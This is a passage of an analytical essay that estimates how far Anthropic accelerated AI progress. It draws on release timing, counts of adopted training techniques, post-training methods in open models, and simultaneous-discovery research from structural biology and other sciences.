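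The releases of 5 February 2026 illustrate the difficulty. Two companies launched comparable models that day, but they had probably been watching each other, and at least one may have chosen the date to avoid being left behind. The timing is therefore weak evidence that they reached the same point independently. The Decoder interpreted Epoch's chart as a sign of fiercer competition, and observed that the steps between leading models had become quicker but smaller. A company in a hurry might well release smaller improvements more often without making faster progress over a year.

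GPT-4's 352-day lead is the closest thing to a test of how a leading company behaves without an equal competitor. OpenAI released nothing in that time that scored higher than GPT-4, which fits the commenter's view that a company slows down when no rival threatens it. It also fits the possibility that OpenAI was working on a much stronger model throughout, since training one takes a long time and a lot of computation. Anthropic was selling Claude during the whole period, so its presence alone evidently did not make OpenAI release a stronger model quickly.

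### A world without Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic is now much larger than the company that alarmed Altman. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Removing Anthropic would probably slow AI down less than its size suggests, because other developers would have rented many of the same chips and hired many of the same people.

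People disagree about how much of Anthropic's funding would otherwise have gone to other AI developers. When Claude 3 came out, one participant in an online discussion guessed that venture capital would have gone to another AI start-up with less interest in safety, and that Google would have spent its share on its own models. Another doubted that Anthropic's fundraising had made it any harder for OpenAI to raise money. If the second participant is right, Anthropic added to total investment, and the replaceability argument is weaker for money than for chips, which were harder to obtain.

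A defender of the company argued in 2026 that critics ignore the likely alternative to Anthropic, a world with only OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the front. That world might have had less research on testing models for dangerous behaviour, less cooperation with Britain's AI Security Institute, and far less money for AI safety. The defender accepted that Anthropic had sped up AI, and was uncertain whether its overall effect was good. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks only speed matters, but it doesn't change the estimate of the speed-up, because a company can make AI safer and also make it arrive sooner.

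Another essay imagines a world in which nobody ever worried about AI risk and OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic never existed. Language models arrive years later, but by then chips are plentiful and companies scale up abruptly, with little thought for safety. The author presents this as a story, not as evidence. The scenario removes far more than Anthropic, and it depends on the same catching-up that Christiano expected if developers had held back RLHF, though nobody has shown how complete that would be.

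The best argument on the other side is that competition between Anthropic and OpenAI now affects much more than one launch date. According to Daily Sabah, Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, around late 2024 after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. After Anthropic released a powerful update to its programming tool, Claude Code, in late 2025, OpenAI put more resources into its own, Codex. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic filed to go public, and OpenAI followed a week later. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs Arena, which compares AI models, said that whenever one company releases something, people bet that the other will soon follow.

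Programming tools may matter more than chatbots here, because AI researchers use them. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of these tools, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. If Anthropic's success with Claude Code gave OpenAI's researchers a good tool three months sooner, and that tool made their work 20% faster, the speed-up would be 91 × 0.2 / 1.2, or about 15 days.

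Both figures in that calculation are assumptions. OpenAI was already developing Codex, and its researchers wanted better tools whether or not Anthropic sold any. But a rival's success can change which product a company works on next, as it seems to have done here, and a few such changes could have a larger combined effect than the launch of ChatGPT two weeks after a rumour.

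## Counting citations and adopted techniques

Accounts of rumours and rushed launches cover only the cases in which somebody talked to a reporter. Counting the techniques that developers adopted covers more cases. Researchers have listed the techniques in published descriptions of large language models and traced each one to whoever introduced it. Anthropic's papers hardly appear in these lists, which suggests its research did not help its rivals a great deal. But the lists leave out most of the places where Anthropic's influence is likely to be.

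### Ten models and 26 innovations

Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) made an early count of this kind in *Who is leading in AI?* They took 26 innovations from a survey of language models, leaving out any that came only from universities. They then read the papers on the ten largest publicly documented models of the time, including Google's PaLM, DeepMind's Gopher and Meta's LLaMA, and recorded which innovations each model used.

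| Company | Innovations on the list | Adoptions by the ten models | Adoptions per innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (without DeepMind) | 14 | 55 | 3.9 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 19 | 3.8 |
| Meta | 3 | 13 | 4.3 |

Developers adopted OpenAI's innovations about a third as often as Google's, largely because OpenAI had about a third as many. A typical innovation from any of the three companies appeared in about four of the ten models.

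None of the techniques that Cottier and colleagues counted originated at Anthropic. The company was also too new for the study's comparison of publications and citations, which ran from 2010 to June 2023. It did appear in a comparison of training runs by computation, where its model Claude 2 ranked third, behind GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. Anthropic had thus become one of the biggest users of computation within about two years of its founding.

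Some work by Anthropic's founders is counted under OpenAI. Judging by the papers that Cottier and colleagues cite, OpenAI's five innovations were RLHF, instruction tuning, the 2020 scaling laws, sparse attention (a cheaper way for a model to relate distant words) and prompting a model with worked examples. Future Anthropic founders co-wrote the papers on RLHF, scaling laws and prompting. Prompting, which came from the GPT-3 paper, must account for at least seven of OpenAI's 19 adoptions, because without it OpenAI would have had fewer than Meta's 13. These adoptions count only if the estimate removes the founders as well as the company.

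The rule for assigning credit causes other problems. Cottier and colleagues credited each innovation to the earliest paper that introduced it, as long as they could reach that paper through the citations in the survey or in one of the model papers. They dropped weight decay, a common way to keep a model from fitting its training data too closely, because its origins may go back to 1943. They credited instruction tuning to OpenAI's InstructGPT paper of March 2022, although Google had described its own version, FLAN, six months earlier. They then counted PaLM as an adopter of OpenAI's innovation because of FLAN-PaLM, a Google model that built on FLAN.

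A bigger problem for judging replaceability is that the first paper gets all the credit, however short its lead. A technique that a rival would have published a week later counts the same as one that nobody else would have thought of for five years.

Citation counts have this problem too, and they are less reliable for young companies. OpenAlex, the public catalogue that Cottier and colleagues used, linked only 81 works to OpenAI, and its record of the GPT-3 paper didn't list the company. The team added 82 more works by hand, which raised OpenAI's total from about 13,000 citations to 20,000. A second catalogue, Semantic Scholar, showed 4.2 times as many citations as OpenAlex for OpenAI's papers, compared with 1.9 times as many on average. Anthropic publishes much of its research on its own websites, so a count of its citations would probably be at least as unreliable.

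A citation also doesn't necessarily mean that anybody used the work. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, cites Anthropic's April 2022 paper on RLHF alongside OpenAI's papers of 2019 and 2020, evidently as part of the standard literature. The citation doesn't show whether any developer trained a model differently because of Anthropic's paper.

### The 36 techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3

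A later list concentrates on pretraining. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations that Meta used for Llama 3 or DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3, two of the strongest open models of 2024. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He selected techniques because the developers had used them, regardless of how often other researchers had cited them.

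His appendix gives the sector and country behind each innovation but not the company, which can be identified from the papers he cites. Most of the names in the table below will be unfamiliar to outsiders. They refer to ways to build the network, divide text into tokens, store numbers more compactly, or spread a training run over thousands of chips.

| Where the work came from | Number | Innovations |
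|---|---|---|
| Google | 6 | Transformer, SwiGLU, grouped-query attention, SentencePiece, memory-efficient attention, GPipe |
| Meta | 6 | Higher base frequency for rotary embeddings, line-level de-duplication, Llama 3 scaling laws, fully sharded data parallelism, multi-token prediction, LLM.int8() (with the University of Washington) |
| DeepSeek | 5 | DeepSeekMoE, multi-head latent attention, auxiliary-loss-free load balancing, its own version of multi-token prediction, its own test of fill-in-the-middle training |
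| Nvidia | 3 | Tensor parallelism, PTD-P, sequence parallelism with selective recomputation |
| Microsoft | 3 | ZeRO, ZeRO-Offload, FP8-LM |
| DeepMind | 1 | Chinchilla scaling laws |
| OpenAI | 1 | Fill-in-the-middle training |
| Other companies | 4 | Rotary position embedding, 8-bit number formats, breadth-first pipelines, zero-bubble pipelines |
| Universities | 7 | Byte-pair encoding, RMSNorm, AdamW, warp specialization, FlashAttention, context parallelism, annealing on high-quality data |
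| Anthropic | 0 | – |

None of the 36 innovations Barnett lists comes from Anthropic. The one OpenAI paper dates from 2022, and no Anthropic founder co-wrote it. Barnett also leaves out the 2020 scaling laws, listing only DeepMind's and the ones Meta worked out for Llama 3. The innovations' age does not explain Anthropic's absence, because 25 of the 36 date from 2021 or later, when the company already existed.

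The most likely explanation is Anthropic's policy of generally not publishing capabilities research, and better pretraining is the clearest example of such research. If Anthropic kept to this policy, it would be missing from Barnett's list however much it had discovered. So the zero is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's pretraining papers did not speed up Meta and DeepSeek, but it is no evidence about how good its unpublished work was.

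Barnett's choice of models also affects the list. By his markings, Llama 3 used 24 of the innovations and DeepSeek-V3 used 17, but they share only five: the Transformer, rotary embeddings, byte-pair encoding, ZeRO and AdamW. A third model would probably have added many more, and if it had been Claude, some of them would presumably have been Anthropic's. Barnett acknowledged that relying on open models meant missing any innovations that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had kept secret.

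Developers also favour their own work. Five of DeepSeek-V3's 17 innovations came from DeepSeek, and Barnett warned that this probably inflated the Chinese share of the list. Two of the five were follow-ups to techniques that Meta and OpenAI had already published, and the original papers are listed separately. Meta contributed a smaller share of Llama 3's innovations, four of 24. This is partly because companies naturally use the methods they invent for their own models, but a company whose models are closed loses the credit it would have given itself.

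Excluding post-training matters most for Anthropic. The best-documented cases of rivals using its work are Meta training Llama 2 on Anthropic's human comparisons and DeepSeek using a constitution for DeepSeek-V3. Barnett traced innovations through both models, but his list could not include either case because both happened after pretraining. Cottier and colleagues did include post-training, but they stopped collecting models on 1 June 2023, a month before Meta released Llama 2.

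Barnett examined whether limits on computing power would slow research. About half of the innovations needed no more computation than OpenAI had used to train GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Nine needed almost no computation, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and can be checked with a brief test. Many groups could have obtained this much computing power, which supports the claim that somebody else would have done the work.

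But these figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at full scale. The computation used by innovations that did need it has also grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year. DeepMind's experiments for Chinchilla took roughly 10^23 operations, a third of what GPT-3 took, and few companies could have run them in 2022. As research becomes more expensive, fewer others could have done it if the first group hadn't.

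### One technique worth more than the other 35

Both lists give every technique equal weight. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much each one contributed. The team is mostly at MIT and includes Jonathan Rosenfeld, who led the 2019 work there on a formula for error.

Their unit is the compute-equivalent gain. If a new method needs 10 units of computation to reach the same error that the old method reaches with 30, its gain is 3. The team removed or replaced one component of a small Transformer at a time and measured how much computation the model then needed. Most changes gave a gain of less than 2. Together, the changes they tested made the Transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of language model that was standard before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly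 overlap.

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the size of the training run. It was about 77-fold at the scale of 2017, and Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the largest budgets of 2023 to estimate a 352-fold advantage. They then split up the total improvement since the LSTM, which they put at 3,360-fold. Because gains multiply, each gain's share is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total. The Transformer's share is ln(352) / ln(3,360) = 5.86 / 8.12, or 72%.

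| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| OpenAI's rule for dividing computation to DeepMind's | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 times | 12% |

The Transformer is one of 36 innovations on Barnett's list, but it improved efficiency more than the other 35 combined. Weighting innovations by efficiency would make Google's lead over OpenAI far larger than the three to one that Cottier and colleagues found. Cottier and colleagues also counted the 2020 scaling laws as an achievement for OpenAI, whereas Gundlach and colleagues treat them as a mistake and attribute the second-largest gain to correcting it.

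The exact shares are uncertain. The team's own models had at most 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are a very long extrapolation, and a small error in the slope would change them considerably. The 3.7 figure also depends on developers having followed OpenAI's rule and then DeepMind's, which is unclear for many models. Other researchers had earlier estimated the whole improvement between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000 times. Gundlach and colleagues suggested that the remaining factor of 6.5 might come from better data, better ways of dividing up text, or many small innovations that nobody has listed.

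Weighting also affects our view of who could have made the discoveries. Google developed the Transformer on a single machine with eight chips, so any well-equipped university could have done the same experiments. But an advantage that grows with scale looks modest in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues pointed out that researchers may not recognise the most valuable innovations until they commit a lot of computation to them. Even if a small experiment makes a technique easy to discover, somebody still has to believe in it enough to fund a large one. That fits the history of scaling, where Baidu had measured the curves in 2017 and OpenAI was the company that bet on them.

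These estimates make it possible to work out what a typical innovation is worth in time. Gundlach and colleagues cite a growth rate for training budgets of 4.1 times a year, and estimate that algorithms improved by 2.1 times a year. Together that is about 8.6 times a year. Most of the smaller innovations gave a gain of less than 1.5, and even a gain of 1.5 is worth only

ln(1.5) / ln(8.6) = 0.19 years

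or about ten weeks. A one-time gain of this kind also disappears as a lead once a rival finds the same thing. If Anthropic had published such a technique a year before anyone else would have, the best models would have been about ten weeks ahead during that year. Afterwards they would have been level again, except for whatever researchers had done with the better models in the meantime.

This measure also leaves out Anthropic's best-known work, because it counts only gains in pretraining efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues named constitutional AI as a method that changes how useful a model is without making pretraining more efficient, so it counts for nothing on their scale, as would RLHF. They also cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to using ten times the computation in pretraining. That is a larger gain than the one from DeepMind's scaling rule, but it too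 falls outside their study.

### Post-training in open models of 2025 and 2026

Barnett suggested extending his catalogue to post-training, which would be a fairer test of Anthropic's influence. A few recent open models give an idea of what it might contain. The stages for the first three come from *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes a model. The developers of those three models released a copy after each stage, so other researchers can check the sequence.

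| Model | Developer | Training after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | Allen Institute for AI | Supervised fine-tuning, then Direct Preference Optimization, then reinforcement learning on checkable answers |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Swiss research institutions | Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then Direct Preference Optimization, then a final alignment stage |
| OLMo 3 7B, RL-Zero version | Allen Institute for AI | Reinforcement learning only |
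| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for each subject, then distillation into one model |

In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model attempts a mathematics problem or writes code, and a program checks the answer or runs tests. This needs no human comparisons or reward model, but it only works on tasks where a program can verify that an answer is correct.

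*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on that year's model, gives the most detail about how the old and new methods fit together. The company first trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. Each went through supervised fine-tuning and then a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a question and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. For tasks with checkable answers, rules and software tests determined the scores.

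For the other tasks, DeepSeek dropped the usual reward model, which it associated with RLHF and extensive human labelling. It wrote rubrics, had the model itself judge answers by them, and trained it to judge better. DeepSeek reported that this worked well with few human labels. It then combined the specialists by training a single model to match their predictions on text that the single model had written.

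None of the stages in the table has an Anthropic name, though you can't tell much from a stage's name about where its data or rules came from. DeepSeek credits its reinforcement learning method to its own earlier work and the final distillation to papers from other groups. The distillation resembles Anthropic's 2021 context distillation because both train one model to reproduce another's probabilities. Researchers were doing that before either company existed, so the resemblance doesn't show that DeepSeek borrowed from Anthropic.

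DeepSeek named constitutional AI in its report on DeepSeek-V3, but the passage on rubrics in *DeepSeek-V4* cites nobody. A citation count would therefore show Anthropic's influence at DeepSeek declining while the company was relying more heavily on a model that judges answers by written criteria. The method may have become too familiar to need a source, or DeepSeek's rubrics may owe more to OpenAI, which had used rubrics for GPT-4, or to DeepSeek's own experiments.

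Learning from preferences has survived alongside checkable rewards. The Allen Institute and the Swiss team both kept a stage of Direct Preference Optimization, whose inventors had tested it on Anthropic's comparisons. The technique that has lost the most ground is the separate reward model trained on large numbers of human judgements, the part of RLHF that Anthropic's 2021 and 2022 papers did most to improve. DeepSeek abandoned it, and the Allen Institute showed with RL-Zero that developers can skip even supervised fine-tuning. The sample is only three developers, and only DeepSeek trains models anywhere near the size of the leading closed ones. This limited evidence suggests that an early start in RLHF was worth less to a developer in 2026 than in 2022.

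Authorship and adoption are much better documented for one case outside training, the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic published this open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data in November 2024. Connecting ten applications to 100 tools can take 1,000 separate connectors without a standard but takes 110 with one, because each application and each tool has to support the standard only once. OpenAI announced support in March 2025 and Google in April. The speed-up is still unknown. OpenAI had offered its own ways for models to call other software since 2023, and one of those, or a standard from somebody else, could have filled the same role. Because rivals adopted Anthropic's standard, we can't observe how soon they would have agreed on another.

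### How secrecy affects the evidence

All of these counts depend on developers describing what they did, and the largest developers have been disclosing less. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of an annual index of AI trends, reports that companies produced over 90% of notable models in 2025, and that developers no longer disclose training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of the systems that took the most resources to train, including OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's.

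In 2023, Cottier and colleagues already had to leave out GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 for lack of information. Most people first encountered RLHF through these models. A count made today would have to rely even more on open models, which mostly come from companies trying to catch up. It would show what those companies took from published research but miss what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic took from one another.

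Openness doesn't fully solve the attribution problem either. Stanford HAI noted that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matched a model with nearly 90 times as many parameters on several tests, and credited this to careful selection and cleaning of data "alone". Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether companies with little computing power can compete, pointed out that Olmo 3's development also involved distillation from other models. If two groups of experts explain the success of one of the best-documented models differently, we can't expect to divide up the credit for a closed one.

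Secrets still spread, and Epoch AI described three routes: researchers gossip, change jobs, and reconstruct rivals' methods from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Within months of OpenAI releasing o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies had their own, sometimes using several times less computation. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that cheaper open models have often matched closed ones in less than a year.

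Epoch AI suggested that part of the reason is a "four minute mile" effect, in which a success persuades others that the same thing is possible, so they work hard on it. As with GPT-3, a quick response doesn't show whether the rivals needed the example, nor would a count of citations.

The quick spread of techniques also limits what Anthropic's policy of withholding capabilities research can achieve. If its unpublished techniques reach rivals within a year through hiring and guesswork, withholding them slows the rivals by less than a year. A technique with a gain of 1.5 would leave them about ten weeks behind until they learned it. The policy may do more good if Anthropic has found a few techniques with much larger gains, but rivals would try hardest to learn about those.

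A company that knew all of a rival's methods would still have most of the work to do. Epoch AI noted that a company that learned them all at once would still need perhaps three months for a new training run. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more computation on experiments than on their final runs, so they apparently can't simply copy what works. This suggests that publishing any one paper saves a rival less time than the paper's importance would imply.

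Anthropic's models may help companies that are catching up more than any paper does. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax might have collected about 100 billion tokens of these outputs, while about 4 billion tokens are enough to transfer much of the ability of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to a smaller model. It guessed that such training could reduce the computation needed several-fold, though it called the evidence patchy.

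A threefold saving from training on Claude's outputs would be worth about six months at the growth rate of 8.6 times a year, far more than a typical innovation on Barnett's list. This saving wouldn't show up in citations, because Anthropic's terms forbid the practice and no company would advertise it. But training on Claude's outputs does little to make a model better than Claude, so it would mainly help followers catch up with the leaders and would add much less to the overall speed-up.

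## Simultaneous discovery and publication experiments in other sciences

The evidence about AI comes from a handful of techniques, and rival companies have rarely disclosed when they started working on them. Other sciences have many more cases and sometimes better records. Researchers have used them to study how often two people make the same discovery independently, and how research changes when knowledge becomes easier or harder to get.

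### The case for inevitability

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published "Are Inventions Inevitable?", which listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for telephone patents at almost the same time. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that once a society has the necessary knowledge, somebody will make the invention.

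Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in a 1961 essay on "singletons and multiples", his names for discoveries made by one person and by several people independently. He had collected 264 multiples, and he argued that most singletons would have been multiples too if other people working on the same problem hadn't stopped when they saw the answer in print. As evidence, he pointed out that scientists hurry to publish for fear that somebody will beat them. If Merton was right, removing any one researcher or company would cause only a short delay.

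Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation, wrote in INSEAD Knowledge that Ogburn and Thomas drew a great deal of criticism because it was unclear what counted as the same discovery in their lists. AI feedback has the same problem, because whether OpenAI or Anthropic came first depends on how broadly one defines the term.

The lists also leave out everything that only one person discovered. The economist Matt Clancy pointed out in *How common is independent discovery?* that they prove multiple discovery is possible but not that it is common, because they don't come from a complete survey of ideas. Merton's argument avoids this problem by treating discoveries credited to one person as hidden multiples, but then almost no evidence could count against it. Testing it requires records of projects whose results someone else published first.

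### Races to publish a protein structure

Structural biology has such records. Journals require researchers who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins to deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive keeps the deposit secret until the paper comes out, or for a year at most. A deposit therefore proves that a team had finished its work before it could see a rival's answer.

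*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses these deposits to find teams that had solved the same protein, or a closely related one, without seeing each other's results. It identifies 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5%. On average, the loser's structure came out 0.36 years (a little over four months) after the winner's.

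In one race to determine the same structure, a team at Leiden University collected its data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine did. Irvine deposited its structure a week before Leiden in spring 2013, and the archive released it on 19 June, nine weeks before Leiden's. Without Irvine's work, the structure would have become public about nine weeks later.

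Four months is not the typical wait for a second discoverer, however. Hill and Stein dropped races that ended less than two weeks apart, and the archive's one-year limit kept the other gaps short. They also counted only rivals who had already finished. The other 95% of projects had no such rival, so the data can't show how long a second discovery would have taken.

Among projects with usable dates, Hill and Stein found 1,778 teams that had collected their data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival's came out, compared with 979 that had already deposited. The teams that had not deposited released their own structures an average of 2.13 years after the rival's. They more often used an existing structure as a template, added further proteins to their papers, and wrote more about what the protein does.

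The 2.13 years are therefore a replication lag, and probably overstate how long the field would have waited without the winning team. The losing teams took longer partly because they needed something new to say. The same could have happened in AI after a laboratory published a technique that others were already working towards. Google's comparison of human and AI feedback, for example, might have been a simpler and earlier paper if Constitutional AI had not existed.

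Hill and Stein also surveyed 822 structural biologists, who put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27%. In the archive's records, the rate was 3%. Only 9% of the scientists they contacted replied, and the most anxious may have been the most likely to reply. Still, the difference weakens Merton's argument, which relies on scientists' haste. It also fits Cottier's suspicion that OpenAI had more time than it feared before a rival matched GPT-3.

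### How often a second discoverer turns up

Clancy compared several estimates of how common simultaneous discovery is. He used an earlier draft of Hill and Stein's paper, so the table gives the updated figure for protein structures.

| Evidence | What researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of 1,947 academics, 1966 | 1.2% had already lost the race on their current project | About 2.5% of projects, if respondents were halfway through |
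| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 3,279 of 67,297 projects were in a late race | 5% |
| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | More than one paper introduced 197 of 3,488 terms in the same year | 5.6%, or perhaps 2–3% without repeats by the same author |
| Medical and biological papers often cited side by side | 10,927 pairs among 29.3 million papers | One pair per 2,700 papers |
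| US patent disputes over who invented first, 1998–2014 | 1,329 decisions against roughly 6.3 million patents | One per 4,700 patents |

The last two rates are almost certainly too low, because the method for papers misses any pair that other researchers rarely cite, and a patent dispute begins only if the patent office notices the overlap.

Clancy then asked how likely it is that somebody would eventually find an idea if its discoverer had given up. If the chance is a constant 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody finds it within 20 years. With Hill and Stein's 5%, this falls to 36%, since 0.95^20 ≈ 0.36. A small change in the yearly chance therefore determines whether somebody would probably find the idea within 20 years, but at any of these rates it probably wouldn't be found soon.

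But the yearly chance probably differs between ideas. Clancy concluded that independent discovery is fairly common for ideas people expect to be important and much rarer for others. In her doctoral thesis, Stein (2021) reported that proteins with more scientific potential attracted more competition and that teams solved them faster but less well. In the *Scooped!* data, structures in a race averaged 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the others.

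This helps explain why the replaceability argument is stronger for AI feedback, whose usefulness was obvious by the end of 2022, than for RLHF, which few people expected to be useful for language models in 2017. The time it would take someone else to discover the same technique can fall from years to months within a short period.

In *Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge*, Bikard (2013) used simultaneous discoveries to compare university and company research. He introduced an automated way to find them, by looking for papers that other researchers cite side by side, and identified 578. Universities and companies had both made 39 of these discoveries, and the companies' versions had more influence on later technology. Bikard (2020), in *Idea twins*, made a larger set of simultaneous discoveries public.

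He compares the method to studying human twins. The idea is the same, so differences in what happens to it should come from its surroundings. Bikard and Marx applied the method to geography in *The Location of Academic Institutions and Knowledge Flow to Industry* and found that companies' inventors tend to overlook academic discoveries made far from centres of commercial research. Comparing the uptake of twin techniques from Anthropic and another laboratory could test whether Anthropic's reputation for safety helped its ideas spread. The method can't show how long a rival would have taken to find an idea that has no twin.

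### Adding knowledge and cutting it off

Even when rivals would have found the same thing, a clear public account may change what they do. Thompson and Hanley (2017), in *Science is Shaped by Wikipedia*, tested this by paying doctoral students to write 43 articles on graduate-level chemistry topics that Wikipedia lacked. They uploaded about half, chosen at random, in January 2015 and kept the rest back for comparison.

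To measure the effect, they compared the wording of each article with that of papers published in 50 chemistry journals during the six months before the upload and during a six-month period that began three months after it. Papers after the upload resembled the uploaded articles more than the trend for the unpublished ones would predict. The difference was about one meaningful word in 300. It was larger among the most closely related papers and came mainly from journals in the lower half of the rankings. In the top half, the effect was close to zero.

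Counting citations would have missed nearly all of this, since only about 0.01% of scientific papers cite Wikipedia. That is another reason not to read much into how rarely other developers cite Anthropic. But the experiment measured wording, not how much sooner anyone made a discovery, and the chemistry was already in textbooks and university courses. It shows what an easy summary adds to knowledge that people could find elsewhere. Such a summary is more like Anthropic's helpful write-ups of RLHF than like a new technique.

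Some of the detailed findings are fragile. In 2017, Thompson and Hanley reported that the effect was generally larger in poorer countries, and that papers listed as references in the new articles gained no extra citations. In a later version, they reported that the effect was strongest in the richest quarter of countries and that the references did gain citations. The result about leading journals would support the view that Anthropic's papers helped followers more than front-runners, but one experiment with 43 articles is weak evidence.

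Thompson and Hanley also describe a natural experiment involving the New York Times. During a strike, its journalists kept choosing medical papers to write about, but the newspaper was not published. Researchers compared these papers with ones it had covered in print, to separate the effect of publicity from the journalists' skill at picking important work. They estimated that coverage raised a paper's first-year citations by 73%. Publicity can therefore spread an idea that experts already had access to, which is relevant to how much ChatGPT helped spread techniques that OpenAI had published years earlier.

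The First World War provides a much larger test in the opposite direction. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, international conferences largely stopped, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted colleagues from Germany and its allies. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger's *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* compares scientists whose fields had relied on leading research from abroad with those whose fields had relied on research from home. The war disrupted both groups' work but cut only the first group off from its main sources.

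The first group's output fell further. They produced less work that earned Nobel nominations and introduced fewer new scientific terms, including terms that later appeared in patents. The best research mattered most. Schwarz and his co-authors found that productivity fell twice as much among scientists who relied on the top 1% of papers as among those who relied on the top 3%. A simple correlation would not have shown that access was the cause because, as the team explained on VoxEU, highly productive scientists, such as the physicists who developed quantum mechanics, often cite one another's work anyway.

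The two sides' research also diverged. According to Clancy's account, the share of citations going to the enemy's papers fell by 85%, and the titles of the two sides' papers became less alike each year until the war ended. If the same ideas had been ready for anyone to find, we would expect the separated groups to have kept finding the same things. Similarly, when the Soviet Union opened up, a Soviet colleague helped an American mathematician with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years.

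This is the strongest evidence against assuming somebody else would soon have done the work. But the war cut scientists off from thousands of papers at once, and those losses may have compounded. Removing one company's papers would do much less damage, because everyone would still have OpenAI's and Google's. The decline among scientists who relied on the top 1% suggests the damage would depend on whether the company's papers included one of the few that mattered.

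### What carries over to AI laboratories

Structural biology resembles AI in that projects are expensive, results are easy to copy, and researchers are secretive. In Hill and Stein's survey, 80% of respondents rarely or never shared their findings before publication. But thousands of teams choose among tens of thousands of proteins, whereas a few AI companies work on many of the same problems. Near-twins should therefore be more common in AI than the 5% found for proteins, at least for techniques with obvious commercial value.

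Having few competitors also makes each one harder to replace. Suppose that n laboratories are looking for the same technique, that each would need 36 months on average, and that its chance of success is the same every month. After the first succeeds, the average wait for the next is

36 / (n − 1) months

The wait is four months with ten laboratories and a year with four. If two of the four share so many former colleagues that they count as one, as OpenAI and Anthropic partly did, the wait rises to 18 months. High computing costs also lengthen the wait, because fewer companies can try.

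The formula also shows that looking only at a company's successes overstates its influence. With four equal laboratories, a technique that Anthropic found first arrived a year earlier than it otherwise would have. But Anthropic would have been first only a quarter of the time, so its work brought the technique forward by three months on average. Constitutional AI attracts attention because Anthropic found it first. A fair estimate of the company's influence would also include the techniques that it found second and so did not speed up.

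Real laboratories don't have a constant chance of success, since a project that has run for two years is usually closer to finishing than one that started last week. AI companies also have no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank, so nobody can count the projects they dropped or kept secret.

### A study of Anthropic's papers

A good study would start with every training method Anthropic published between, say, 2021 and 2025, not only the famous ones. Independent experts would write a strict and a broad definition of each technique before the search for rivals began. Hill and Stein similarly repeated their analysis with only identical proteins. If the two definitions gave very different answers, much of the dispute would be about what counts as the same technique.

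Researchers would then need to find out when somebody at each rival company first proposed the technique, when it first worked, when it went into a product, and when the team learned of Anthropic's version. They would also need to know about abandoned projects. Companies probably have much of this in run logs, code histories and internal messages. An outside auditor could extract the dates without revealing the methods.

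Where a rival had the technique working before it learned of Anthropic's, the gap between the two dates would give the technique speed-up directly. Unfinished projects need a statistical estimate. Suppose that comparable projects ran for 240 months in total before they succeeded or stopped because Anthropic had published, and that 20 of them succeeded, or one per 12 months of work. If two rivals were still working on a technique when Anthropic published it, the expected wait for one of them to succeed would have been about six months. The researchers could then repeat the calculation after merging teams that had exchanged staff or commented on each other's drafts.

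An experiment would avoid some of these assumptions. Anthropic could select finished papers that it was equally willing to publish now or in six months, pair them by topic and likely readership, and randomly choose one of each pair to delay. Researchers would compare how quickly each method appeared in other developers' papers, code and internal records. Anthropic would need many papers. Thompson and Hanley learned little from their second set of articles, 45 on econometrics, because so few people read them. News of the delayed papers would also spread through former colleagues, and Anthropic might reasonably refuse to delay work that made AI safer.

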